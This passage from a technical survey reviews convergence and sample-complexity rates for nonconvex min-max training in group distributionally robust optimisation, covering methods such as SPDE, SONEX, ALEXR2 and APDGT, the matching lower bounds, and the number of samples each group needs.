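*Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang et al., September 2026) achieves the same rate with a single loop. Each iteration of its method, SPDE, takes an extragradient step in both w and λ, adds momentum to the update of λ, and moves the reference point slightly towards the new w. The reference point is a second copy of the model's parameters, so SPDE needs the extra memory that extrapolating only the group weights avoids.

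All the rates in the table assume that the weighted risk is smooth and that the sampled gradients are correct on average and have bounded variance.

| Method | Further conditions | What becomes smaller than ε | Sampled gradients | Cost of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic descent-ascent | group risks have bounded slopes | gradient of the Moreau envelope | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times |
| SAPD+ | nested loops | gradient of the Moreau envelope | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
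| SPDE | single loop | gradient of the Moreau envelope | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| SPDE | single loop | distance from game stationarity | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |

Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 multiplies the required computation by 100 million for descent-ascent and by a million for SPDE's guarantee about Φ. The computation grows much more slowly with exact gradients. Zhang, Xu and So achieve 1/ε³ for Φ and 1/ε^2.5 for the game, and prove that a broad class of methods can do no better.

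These rates describe how the number of sampled gradients grows, but they don't predict training time. For L = 1, a noise variance of 1 and ε = 0.1, the constants in SPDE's theorem for game stationarity give a bound of more than 10²⁵ sampled gradients. The proof's constants are not optimised, and a real run might need far fewer.

The smoothness assumption also excludes many neural networks. Lin and colleagues extended the 1/ε⁸ rate to losses with kinks, and they mention networks with ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero. However, their theorem allows only kinks that bend upwards, as the kinks in Φ do. It doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks, because a ReLU can also create a downward kink. For example, the squared error (1 − max(0, w))² is flat for negative w and then starts to fall with a slope of −2.

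### Do extragradient and optimistic updates help?

In convex problems, looking ahead can stop the model and the weights from circling the solution. For nonconvex losses, Mahdavinia and colleagues analysed the extragradient and optimistic methods, which look ahead in both w and λ. They found the same rates as for plain descent-ascent, 1/ε⁶ with exact gradients and 1/ε⁸ with sampled ones.

Look-ahead removes an extra term from the earlier bound for descent-ascent, of order 1/ε⁴ for exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ for sampled ones. This improvement matters little when ε is small, because the main terms are larger by a factor of 1/ε². Mahdavinia and colleagues also constructed problems on which both methods need about 1/ε⁶ exact gradients with the step sizes from their theorem, though other step sizes might do better.

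The small steps in w explain the slow rate. In the theorem for sampled gradients, the step size for w is of order ε⁶ and the step size for λ is of order ε². When the envelope's gradient is about ε, each step in w lowers the envelope by only about ε⁶ × ε² = ε⁸. The steps in w have to be small so that the weights λ can adjust as the worst group changes.

With such small steps, plain descent-ascent also cycles very little, so look-ahead has little cycling to remove. In the two-group example, plain descent-ascent spirals outward only until the weights reach 0 and 1. After that, w stays in a loop that extends about ½√(η/γ) on either side of zero, where η is the step size for w and γ is the step size for the weight. When η is a ten-thousandth of γ, the loop extends about 0.005 on either side, and every point on it passes the stationarity test at ε = 0.1.

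SPDE also uses a look-ahead step, so its better rate must depend on the features it adds, such as the moving reference point. None of these results covers a method that extrapolates only the group weights.

In a small experiment, Mahdavinia and colleagues trained a network of the kind used to generate images to imitate a normal distribution. The optimistic method reduced the gradient faster than descent-ascent, Adam and three other methods. It worked best when its correction was 1% of the standard size and became unstable when the correction was more than half the standard size.

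### What a penalty on the weights buys

The min-max problem becomes easier if we penalise uneven weights. Subtracting (τ/2)(λ_1² + … + λ_K²) from the weighted risk makes the objective strongly concave in λ, so each w has a single best λ and the maximum over λ no longer has kinks. The KL penalty that produces the softened maximum has a similar effect, but its gradient grows without limit as a weight approaches zero, so it doesn't quite meet the conditions of these theorems.

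The number of sampled gradients needed now depends on the condition number κ = L/τ, which is large when the penalty is weak. SAPD+ and SPDE need about κ/ε⁴, and descent-ascent needs about κ³/ε⁴. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* that κ/ε⁴ is the best possible rate for a broad class of methods. Previous lower bounds grew only like the cube root of κ.

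For a fixed κ, halving ε takes 16 times as much computation, as in ordinary training. But the penalised problem has a different solution from the original, so a more accurate answer to the original problem needs a weaker penalty.

The penalty lowers the worst-group risk by at most τ/2 at any w, but it can change the gradient of the Moreau envelope by as much as √(2Lτ). Keeping that change below ε/2 requires τ to be at most ε²/(8L), which makes κ at least 8L²/ε². With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, τ is 0.00125 and κ is 800. When κ is of order 1/ε², the rate κ/ε⁴ becomes 1/ε⁶, the same as without a penalty.

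Game stationarity allows a stronger penalty, because the penalty changes the gradient in λ by at most τ. So τ only needs to shrink in proportion to ε, which makes κ of order 1/ε and gives SPDE's rate of 1/ε⁵.

Adding a penalty worsens the guarantee for descent-ascent. With κ of order 1/ε², the method's bound of κ³/ε⁴ becomes 1/ε¹⁰, whereas the direct analysis gives 1/ε⁸.

### A chain of hidden coordinates

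Wu, Gu and Yang proved in September 2026 that 1/ε⁶ is the best possible rate for Φ in this general setting among zero-respecting methods. These methods start with every variable at zero and change a variable only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry for it. They include descent-ascent, extragradient and their usual momentum versions.

The proof constructs a problem whose variables form a chain. At the start, only the first variable has a nonzero gradient. Each later variable gets one only after the variable before it has moved, so a method has to move them one at a time. The norm of the Moreau envelope's gradient stays above ε until the last model parameter in the chain moves.

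The length of the chain gives the rate for exact gradients. The chain has about 1/ε² stages in w, as in the hardest single-loss problems, and a block of about 1/ε dual variables separates each stage from the next. This makes about 1/ε³ links, and a method can uncover at most one per gradient.

Noise makes each dual link harder to find. The true gradient entry for the next dual variable is of order ε^1.5. In the sampled gradient, this entry is usually zero, but with a probability p of about ε³ it is the true entry divided by p. The sampled gradient is correct on average and its variance stays bounded, but a method has to draw about 1/ε³ samples to find each link. With about 1/ε³ links, the total is about 1/ε⁶ samples. At ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, there are 100 stages with 10 dual variables each and 1,000 samples per dual variable, or a million samples.

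The problem constructed for the lower bound is quite unlike group DRO. It has about 1/ε³ dual variables, a number that grows as ε shrinks, whereas group DRO has one weight per group. Its objective is also nonlinear in the dual variables, while the weighted risk in group DRO is linear in λ. The lower bound therefore does not rule out faster methods when the number of groups is small and fixed.

Wu and colleagues also leave open whether a method outside the zero-respecting class could do better, and whether a similar lower bound holds for stationarity of the game.

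### Why variance reduction doesn't change the rate

Variance reduction is a standard way to make noisy gradient estimates more accurate. Like ALEXR, it evaluates the same people at the old and new parameters so that much of the noise cancels. It can then update its previous gradient estimate with little computation instead of starting again. For a single nonconvex loss, this lowers the number of sampled gradients needed from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε³, provided that a small change in the parameters changes the sampled gradients only slightly on average.

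Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also developed a variance-reduced version of SPDE. The table shows what happens as the penalty on the weights shrinks.

| Method | Fixed penalty | Penalty of order ε, for the game | Penalty of order ε², for Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDE | κ/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε⁶ |
| Variance-reduced SPDE | κ^1.5/ε³ | 1/ε^4.5 | 1/ε⁶ |

Variance reduction removes a factor of 1/ε but adds a factor of √κ. For Φ, κ has to be of order 1/ε², so √κ is of order 1/ε and the two factors cancel. For the game, κ is only of order 1/ε, so variance reduction still gives a net improvement by a factor of order 1/√ε.

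A better variance-reduction method can't avoid this either. Song and Xu (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction* that zero-respecting methods need about 1/ε⁶ rounds, even if they can evaluate any finite number of points on the same sample in each round. This lower bound holds even when the sampled gradients meet the smoothness condition that makes variance reduction work for a single loss.

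### How the number of groups enters

None of these rates mentions K, because the number of groups is hidden in the constants. Wu and colleagues give the full lower bound as a multiple of

L³D²Δσ²/ε⁶

where D is the diameter of the set of allowed dual variables and σ² limits the variance of the sampled gradients. The upper bound for SAPD+ depends on L and D in the same way. For group weights, D is √2 for any K of at least two, since that is the distance between putting all the weight on one group and putting it all on another.

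The smoothness constant L does depend on K, because it applies to w and λ together and so has to cover how quickly the vector of K group risks changes as w moves. If moving w by one unit can change every group's risk by G, the vector can change by √K × G. L can therefore grow like √K, and L³ like K^1.5. At that rate, going from 4 groups to 100 would multiply the upper bound by 125.

Part of this growth comes from the choice of units. If we multiply all the weights by √K and divide the weighted sum by √K, the problem stays the same, but L no longer grows with K. D² now grows like K, and going from 4 groups to 100 multiplies the bound by 25.

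Yang and colleagues avoid the √K differently. They measure a change in the group risks by the largest change in any one group's risk, instead of by the length of the vector of changes. This suits the exponential update, whose guarantees usually depend on log K, but the rate they obtain in ε is slower, at 1/ε⁸.

### What a stationary point promises the worst-off group

The guarantee for Φ limits how much better a nearby model could be. If the envelope's gradient has norm at most ε, then the worst-group risk of any model within distance r of ŵ is at most εr + Lr²/2 lower than the risk at ŵ. With ε = 0.01, L = 2 and r = 0.1, the improvement is at most 0.011. At r = 1 the limit is 1.01, which rules nothing out when risks lie between 0 and 1, so a much better model could exist a little further away.

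There is no guarantee about the level of the risk itself. In the two-group example, the only exact stationary point is the min-max solution, but many poor models pass the approximate test:

| ε | Passing models near the solution | Their worst-group risk | Other passing models | Their worst-group risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | w within 0.025 of 0 | at most 0.650 | w at least 0.93 from 0 | at least 0.976 |
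| 0.01 | w within 0.0025 of 0 | at most 0.634 | w at least 1.49 from 0 | at least 0.998 |

The models far from zero pass the test because the loss is almost flat for the group on which they perform badly. A stricter test rejects some of them, but those that still pass have even higher risks.

This matters when min-max training starts from an ordinary model, as it did in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. The model w = 1, which fits only group A, passes at ε = 0.1 before min-max training begins. Further training could still lead from there to w = 0, but the guarantee doesn't require it. Other losses have exact stationary points with a high worst-group risk, and this can happen even for a single neuron.

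The guarantees usually bound the expected squared gradient norm of a model picked at random from the whole training run. If that expectation is at most ε², the gradient norm exceeds 2ε with probability at most 1/4. Practitioners normally keep the last model or the one with the best validation score, and the theorems cover neither.

Claims about these methods sometimes go beyond what the theorems prove. Yang and colleagues write in their conclusion that their algorithm converges to the optimal solution, but their theorem proves only that the expected gradient of the Moreau envelope is small. In the experiment by Mahdavinia and colleagues, descent-ascent and the optimistic method stabilised sooner than the other methods but appeared to reach a worse solution. They concluded that comparing methods by their gradients alone may not be very informative.

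Yang and colleagues suggest stopping when the worst group's risk levels off. This criterion is based on the quantity that matters, but it would also stop a run in the flat region of the two-group example, where one group's risk is close to 1.

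## Does having only a few groups make the problem easier?

The 1/ε⁶ lower bound doesn't rule out faster methods for group DRO, which has only a few group weights and an objective that is linear in them. Some recent methods use this structure to reach a rate of 1/ε⁵, but for a weaker kind of stationary point. A 1/ε⁵ guarantee about Φ itself needs a further condition on the groups' gradients.

### Replacing the weights with a threshold

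These methods treat group DRO as a coupled compositional problem, which means minimising an average of the form

(1/K) × [ f(R_1(w)) + … + f(R_K(w)) ]

The problem is compositional because it applies an outer function f to risks that training can only estimate, and coupled because each risk has its own data. The worst-group risk isn't an average over groups, but a threshold s turns it into one:

min over w and s of s + (1/k) Σ max(0, R_i(w) − s)

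For any w, minimising this expression over s gives the average risk of the k worst groups. With risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and k = 2, setting s = 0.3 gives 0.3 + 0.3/2 = 0.45, the average of the two highest risks. With k = 1, the minimum is Φ(w).

The group weights are now the slopes of the outer function. A group has a weight of 0 if its risk is below the threshold and 1/k if its risk is above it. But a small error in a group's estimated risk can move the estimate across the threshold and change the group's weight from one value to the other.

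Smoothing the outer function replaces this jump with a ramp. The weight of group i becomes (R_i(w) − s)/τ, limited to between 0 and 1/k. This has the same effect as subtracting the quadratic penalty (τ/2)(λ_1² + … + λ_K²) described earlier. For the three risks above and k = 1:

| τ | Best threshold s | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0, 0.125, 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.167, 0.267, 0.567 |

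### SONEX step by step

Hu, Zhu and Yang (2023), in *Non-Smooth Weakly-Convex Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization*, introduced SONX, which keeps the kink in the outer function and takes plain gradient steps. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization*, added smoothing and momentum to get SONEX. For group DRO, SONEX first estimates every group's risk from an initial batch, then repeats these steps:

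1. Draw B of the K groups at random and a batch of examples from each.
2. Update the running estimate u_i of each drawn group's risk.
3. Compute the drawn groups' gradients and weight them by the slopes of the smoothed outer function at the estimates from before step 2.
4. Blend the result into a running average of past gradients, called momentum.
5. Move w and s against this average, or use it in an Adam step.

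Using the earlier estimates in step 3 avoids the small bias that standard group DRO has in its step on w.

Step 2 is:

new u_i = (1 − a)u_i + a × (loss now) + c × (loss now − loss at the previous w)

Both losses come from the same examples, as in ALEXR, so much of the noise cancels. Suppose a group's estimate is 0.50 and the last step on w lowered its true risk from 0.50 to 0.48. The new batch happens to be hard, with a loss of 0.60 at the previous parameters and 0.58 now. With a = 0.01, an ordinary moving average (c = 0) gives 0.501. With c = 0.99, the correction lowers this to 0.481, close to the true risk of 0.48.

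If SONEX draws only some of the groups at each step, the estimates for the other groups stay fixed while w changes. The proof uses a larger correction to compensate. When a is small, c is about K/B, so drawing one of four groups means multiplying the last change by about four.

Because of this correction, SONEX has to store the previous parameters, as ALEXR does.

### Where the rate comes from

SONEX's theorem uses τ = kε, and this smoothing lowers the objective by at most ε/2. A smaller τ makes the ramp steeper, so the gradient of the smoothed objective can change at a rate of order 1/ε as w moves. The algorithm therefore takes steps of order ε³ on w. When the gradient has length ε, each step reduces the smoothed objective by about ε³ × ε² = ε⁵, which gives about 1/ε⁵ steps.

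If each step uses b examples from each of B groups, the full bound on the number of steps is of order K/(B√b ε⁵). Each step uses Bb examples, so the total number of examples is of order K√b/ε⁵. Increasing b therefore reduces the number of steps but increases the total number of examples.

When k = 1, the factor K understates the effect of the number of groups, because the theorem treats the slope of the outer function as a constant, although in the averaged form that slope is K. Carrying the slope through the proof gives a bound that grows roughly like K³. If k is instead a fixed share of the groups, such as 15%, the slope stays the same as K grows.

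The theorem assumes that the group risks are smooth and have bounded slopes, that the sampled losses and gradients have bounded variance, and that a small move in w changes the sampled losses only slightly on average. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove the same rate in ε for Adam-type steps if the step sizes for individual parameters stay within fixed limits. The bound grows as the 2.5th power of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower, so a hundredfold range of step sizes makes it 100,000 times as large.

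### ALEXR2 and losses with kinks

SONEX doesn't cover group risks that have kinks. ALEXR2 allows kinks that bend upwards, provided the outer function is convex and never decreases, as in group DRO. It uses a Moreau envelope to smooth first the outer function and then the whole objective.

Like SAPD+, ALEXR2 has nested loops. The inner loop penalises moving away from the current w and uses ALEXR to solve the penalised problem approximately. The outer loop moves w towards the inner loop's answer, with momentum or Adam. The theorem requires about 1/ε² outer steps, each with about 1/ε³ inner steps, so the total is again 1/ε⁵, apart from logarithmic factors.

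The number of inner steps is proportional to K/(Bb) + 1. Until Bb reaches about K, larger batches therefore reduce the number of steps without increasing the total number of examples much. This scaling is better than SONEX's dependence on b. ALEXR2 also does not need the condition on how sampled losses change, but its basic guarantee applies only to the smoothed objective.

### What does SONEX actually find?

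SONEX's theorem guarantees an approximate ε-stationary point. At such a point, some choice of group weights gives a weighted gradient of length at most ε, and those weights would be optimal if the K group risks were replaced by some values each within ε of the true ones. For group DRO, this is very close to game stationarity.

Like game stationarity, it can be much weaker than a guarantee about Φ. In the earlier example with risks of 0.5 + 0.1w and 0.5 − 0.1w, the model at w = 0.1 satisfies it at ε = 0.01, because target risks of 0.5 for both groups are within 0.01 of the actual risks, 0.51 and 0.49, and make equal weights optimal. The solution is at w = 0, which is 0.1 away, or ten times ε. SONX has a slower rate, 1/ε⁶, but its guarantee is stronger because it is about Φ itself.

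Chen, Wang and colleagues close this gap by assuming that the groups' gradients are linearly independent. Under this assumption, a small change in w can move all the groups' risks to their targets at once, and the weights are optimal at the new point. SONEX's 1/ε⁵ guarantee therefore extends to Φ. A similar result for ALEXR2 requires the same assumption, smooth group risks and a final run of ALEXR.

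For group DRO, the gradients can be linearly independent only if s counts as a parameter. At a stationary point, some weighted average of the tied groups' gradients in w is zero, so those gradients are linearly dependent. Including s appends −1 to each gradient of R_i − s, so the same weighted average now has −1 as its last entry and is no longer zero.

The theorem measures the gradients' independence by δ, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of their inner products. In the example above, δ is 0.02, so the gradients are nearly dependent and correcting a small difference in risk takes a large move in w. At the solution of the two-group example with the loss that levels off, δ is 1.08.

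This is the clearest benefit of having few groups. A network with millions of parameters can easily have 30 independent gradients, though nothing guarantees this. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the smallest eigenvalue at the end of training. It was between 0.021 and 0.035 in three runs with 30 groups of tissue images, and it was 0.27 and 0.90 in two runs with 16 groups of celebrity photographs. They report no value for their largest problem, which had 1,252 groups.

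Positive values for a few trained models are only weak evidence, because the theorem requires a single δ that works at every sufficiently accurate stationary point of the smoothed objective. The accuracy requirement is also very strict. With 30 groups, δ = 0.021 and the other constants set to 1, ε must be below about 10⁻⁶, which makes 1/ε⁵ about 10³⁰.

### Group DRO experiments

Chen, Wang and colleagues trained image and text networks to lower the average loss of the worst 15% of groups. They used tissue images from Camelyon17, grouped by hospital and slide; Amazon reviews, grouped by user; and the celebrity photographs. They compared SONEX, using Adam-type steps, with SONX and with a version of standard group DRO adapted to the same objective. SONEX did best, judging by curves averaged over three runs.

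The comparison doesn't show whether smoothing caused the improvement, since SONEX also had the advantage of Adam-type steps over SONX's plain ones.

The experiments also used much smaller values of c than the theorem's formula gives. The researchers tried values between 0.01 and 0.2. The formula gives about 4 for the celebrity photographs, where each batch contained 4 of the 16 groups, and more than 150 for the Amazon reviews, where each batch contained 8 of the 1,252 groups. The running estimates were therefore close to ordinary moving averages, without most of the correction that the proof relies on.

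ALEXR2 was tested on a different fairness problem, in which small networks were trained to rank people well in income and re-offending data while limiting differences in error rates between two groups. It produced better rankings than the earlier methods, with similar violations of the limits. Because this training constrained differences between groups instead of minimising the worst group's risk, the results are not evidence about worst-group risk.

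### Does 1/ε⁵ contradict the lower bound?

SONEX's basic guarantee doesn't contradict the lower bound, because it is for a weaker kind of stationarity than the bound covers. SPDE already reaches game stationarity at a rate of 1/ε⁵ for general nonconvex-concave problems, so SONEX's basic rate isn't evidence that having few groups makes training easier.

The sizes of the penalties support the same conclusion. When k is fixed, SONEX's penalty is of order ε, the same order as in SPDE's 1/ε⁵ guarantee for game stationarity. Song and Xu's hard problem is strongly concave in its dual variables, but its strong-concavity constant shrinks like ε², the size that gives 1/ε⁶.

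SONEX's 1/ε⁵ guarantee about Φ is harder to reconcile. The independence condition can explain it, but the assumption about sampled losses can't, because Song and Xu proved their bound under a stronger version of that assumption. Their problem has m model parameters and 2m dual variables, with m of order 1/ε². It fails the independence condition because the 2m functions that multiply the dual variables can't all have independent gradients in an m-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues' problem also has more dual variables than model parameters when ε is small, so it fails the condition too.

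Group DRO also differs from both constructions in where the noise enters. Both constructions use noise to hide links between dual variables, while their gradients in the model parameters are exact. Wu and colleagues suggest that their noisy problem may need only about 1/ε² gradients in the model parameters but 1/ε⁶ in the dual variables.

In group DRO, the objective's slope in λ_i is R_i(w), whatever the other weights are. An algorithm doesn't have to change one group weight to find the slope in another, so a chain of this kind can't be built from the group weights. The noise comes from sampling people's losses and gradients, and how the risks combine into the objective is known exactly.

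None of these papers proves a 1/ε⁵ guarantee about Φ without the independence condition, even when K is small and fixed. Their best rate for Φ without that condition is 1/ε⁶. With one group, the problem is ordinary training, which needs about 1/ε⁴ sampled gradients in general. The best possible rate for a few groups could lie anywhere between 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶.

### A condition on the group weights

*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (February 2026) replaces concavity with an extended Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition. For any w, this requires that

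available slope in λ ≥ μ × (shortfall)^p

The shortfall is the difference between the worst-group risk and the current weighted risk. The available slope measures how quickly an allowed change in the weights could reduce the shortfall. The constant μ is positive, and p is between 0 and 1. A smaller p rules out long stretches where the weights are far from optimal but the available slope is small.

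The method uses variance reduction and a moving reference point, and reaches game stationarity at these rates, where N is the number of training examples:

| Exponent p | Fixed training set | Unlimited new samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or less | √N/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| 1 | √N/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ |

Group DRO satisfies the condition with p = 1, because concavity and a bounded set of weights are sufficient. It can't satisfy the condition with a smaller p if groups can come arbitrarily close to a tie. Suppose two groups' risks differ by g and all the weight is on the better-off group. The shortfall is g and the available slope is g/√2. If p < 1, no fixed positive μ keeps g/√2 above μg^p as g approaches zero. Min-max training tends to produce near-ties, so the faster rates don't apply where they would be most useful.

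A quadratic penalty of fixed strength does give p = 1/2, but μ then shrinks with the penalty.

For plain group DRO with unlimited samples, the 1/ε⁶ rate is slower than SPDE's 1/ε⁵ for the same kind of stationarity. The fixed-dataset rate, √N/ε⁴, is more useful. With the 4,795 bird photographs and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 7 × 10⁹, compared with 10¹⁰ for 1/ε⁵, ignoring constants. An earlier method had already achieved the √N/ε⁴ rate for objectives concave in the dual variable, so the main advance is for objectives that aren't. The fixed-dataset guarantee covers only losses on the training examples, not the group risks.

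### When each group's data is in a different place

When hospitals or phones cannot pool their data, the group weights are difficult to handle in practice, because making them sum to one requires information from every site. Luo, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Finite-Sum Optimization*, avoid the need for a central coordinator with APDGT, a method in which each site communicates only with its neighbours in a network.

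APDGT uses the same threshold s as the smoothed objective above with k = 1. Each site computes its own weight as (R_i(w) − s)/τ, limited to between 0 and 1. If three sites have risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, with τ = 0.4 and s = 0.1, their weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These sum to 1.75 instead of 1, so the threshold has to rise. At s = 0.25 the weights are 0, 0.125 and 0.875, which sum to 1.

No site has direct access to this total. Each keeps its own copy of the model and the threshold, and running estimates of the network's total weight and weighted gradient. The sites repeatedly average these quantities with their neighbours' while updating their models and thresholds. APDGT gradually reduces τ to zero, so the smoothed objective approaches the true maximum.

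A simpler approach is to raise each site's loss to a high power and minimise the sum, which ordinary decentralised methods can do. But with 100 sites, the power has to be about 49 to guarantee that the resulting measure is within 10% of the largest loss. Luo and colleagues note that high powers can greatly enlarge the gradients and destabilise training. The quadratic penalty changes the maximum by at most τ/2, regardless of the number of sites.

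For smooth nonconvex losses, Luo and colleagues proved that APDGT reaches an ε-stationary point within about 1/ε³ iterations. They measure stationarity using the gradients of sites whose losses are close to the largest. This rate isn't comparable with SONEX's 1/ε⁵, because APDGT requires each site to compute its exact loss and gradient at every iteration. Their test on real data used logistic regression, a convex problem, to classify images of clothing, so it gives little evidence of how the method would perform with neural networks.

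APDGT protects the worst-off site, but this may not protect the worst-off demographic group. If every hospital treats patients from both groups A and B, a model could have similar average losses at all the hospitals and still serve group B badly at each one.

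## How many samples from each group are needed?

The rates so far count gradients, which training can compute repeatedly from the same people's data. This section considers how many people from each group the data must include for the model to do well on new members of that group. With a fixed data set, training has only n_i examples from group i. With on-demand sampling, it can request a fresh example from any group, as when a hospital recruits more patients. On-demand sampling can need far fewer examples in total, but the efficient algorithms that achieve this rely on convex losses.

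### What a fixed data set allows

Let U be the largest difference, over all groups and all models in the class, between a group's average training loss and its true risk. The model with the lowest worst-group training loss then has a true worst-group risk at most 2U above the lowest in the class. This is because its true worst-group risk is at most U above its worst-group training loss, which is no higher than that of the min-max model, the model with the lowest true worst-group risk. The min-max model's worst-group training loss is in turn at most U above its true worst-group risk.

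A bound on U is called a uniform convergence bound because it holds for every model at once. For yes-or-no predictions, U is of order √(d/n), where n is the size of the smallest group and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 3 for straight-line classifiers in the plane. Getting within ε of the best worst-group risk this way takes about d/ε² examples from every group, or Kd/ε² in total for K groups.

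### From regret to worst-group risk

With on-demand sampling, most proofs treat training as T rounds of the game between the learner and the opponent, with the weighted risk as the score. A player's regret is the average amount per round by which the best fixed choice, picked in hindsight, would have improved that player's score. Let S be the average score over the run. The proof has three steps:

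1. The opponent could have put all the weight on any one group throughout. So each group's average risk over the run is at most S plus the opponent's regret.
2. The learner could have used the min-max model throughout. Its weighted risk never exceeds its worst-group risk, so S is at most the min-max value plus the learner's regret.
3. If the losses are convex, averaging the parameters gives a model whose risk in each group is at most that group's average risk over the run.

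Together, these steps imply that the averaged model's worst-group risk exceeds the min-max value by at most the sum of the two regrets. The argument for the mixtures described earlier is similar, but that method trains a model to completion in every round, while here the learner takes a single gradient step.

### The rates for convex losses

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, no gradient is longer than G, and the set of allowed parameters has diameter D. Leaving out constants, the number of samples needed to get within ε is:

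| Work | Draws in each step | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | one, every group equally likely | K²(G²D² + log K)/ε² |
| Soma and colleagues | one, groups drawn by weight | (G²D² + K log K)/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues, first method | one from every group | K(G²D² + log K)/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues, second method | one, groups drawn by weight | (G²D² + K log K)/ε² |
| Lower bound for any method | any | (G²D² + K)/ε² |

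*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) improved on standard group DRO by changing how the algorithm draws groups. The standard algorithm draws each of the K groups equally often. When one group has nearly all the weight, only one draw in K moves the model much, and that step has to be K times as large to compensate.

Soma and colleagues draw a group with probability equal to its weight and take an ordinary gradient step. To update the weights, they divide the measured loss by the group's weight. For a group with a weight of 0.1 and a loss of 0.5, the estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 0.5.

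In tests with linear models on census data, with six groups defined by race and sex, the method converged faster than standard group DRO. On artificial data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, its advantage grew with the number of groups.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found a flaw in the original proof. The proof compared the opponent with weights fixed before the run, but the group that ends up worst depends on the random draws. That dependence creates the same upward bias as taking the maximum over a small batch. They fixed this with an algorithm designed for choices that depend on earlier draws. The 2025 revision, retitled *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, also has a corrected bound with a factor of log K.

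The constants matter in practice. With K = 10, GD = 1 and ε = 0.1, the revised bound is about 9,400 samples, while the lower-bound formula without its constant gives 1,100. For the first method of Zhang and colleagues, the bound that holds with 95% probability is 7.8 million samples.

### Why every group costs at least 1/ε²

Soma and colleagues prove their lower bound using two versions of a problem with one parameter, w, between 0 and 1. In the first, the last group has risk 1/2 + δw and the other K − 1 groups each have risk 1/2 + δ(1 − w), so the worst group's risk is lowest at w = 1/2. In the second, one of those K − 1 groups has a risk higher by δ, and the best choice is w = 1. For every w, the worst group's risk is at least δ/4 above its minimum in at least one version.

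The learner therefore has to find out which version it faces. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + δ takes about 1/δ² flips. Since any of the K − 1 groups could be the unusual one, the learner needs about K/δ² samples in total. The risks are linear, so this requirement does not come from nonconvexity or the size of the model.

The bound is for a problem in which almost every group could be the worst. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) develops algorithms that focus on data from the hardest groups, which can save samples when only a few groups are hard.

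### Why learning together costs d + K

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, showed how K groups can share most of the samples needed for learning. For a finite class H of models, they bound the number of samples by (log |H| + K log K)/ε², ignoring constants and the failure probability, and prove a nearly matching lower bound. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, studied infinite classes of VC dimension d, for which the rate is (d + K)/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

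Fewer samples are enough because the two players use different information. The learner looks for a model that does well on the current mixture of groups. Each example from that mixture can be used to test every model in the class, so the learner needs about d/ε² examples in total. The opponent only measures how well the current model does in each group, which takes about 1/ε² examples per group, however large d is. The model keeps changing, but the proof only requires the measurement errors to average out over the run, so the opponent's total is still about K/ε².

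With d = 100, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, and without constants and logarithms:

| Approach | Formula | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| One group alone | d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Ten groups together, on demand | (d + K)/ε² | 11,000 |
| Ten groups separately | Kd/ε² | 100,000 |

Training with ten groups takes 11,000 examples, only 10% more than training with one. These can be spread unevenly across the groups. If one group is the hardest throughout, it might supply 10,100 examples and the others 100 each. Because nobody knows in advance which group will be hardest, a sampling plan fixed beforehand would take 10,000 from every group.

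The original proof by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also had a flaw, because their algorithm reused one batch of K examples for K rounds, and after the first few rounds the model depended on the batch meant to test it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the three later changed the algorithm, and the sample bound in the revised *On-Demand Sampling* still has an extra K log K/ε² term.

Their algorithm for finite classes also produces a random choice among models. A majority vote gives a single classifier, but it can be wrong whenever half the models are, so its error can be twice that of the random choice. If the best worst-group error is 20%, the vote's worst-group error is guaranteed only to be at most 40% plus ε.

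### How often must the sampling plan change?

On-demand sampling is slow if every new example requires another round of recruitment. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that about √K rounds are enough to achieve the (d + K)/ε² rate, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier algorithm with this rate needed about (log K)/ε² rounds.

If some model in the class is perfect for every group, even three rounds help a lot. In one of their examples, with d = 10,000 and 100 groups, one group needs 10,000 examples, ten need 1,000 each and the other 89 need only 100 each. The learner doesn't know which groups are which. Leaving out constants, the cheapest plans are:

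| Rounds | Plan | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 from every group | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 from every group, then 10,000 from the one still unlearned | 110,000 |
| 3 | 100 from every group, 1,000 from the 11 still unlearned, then 10,000 from the last | 31,000 |

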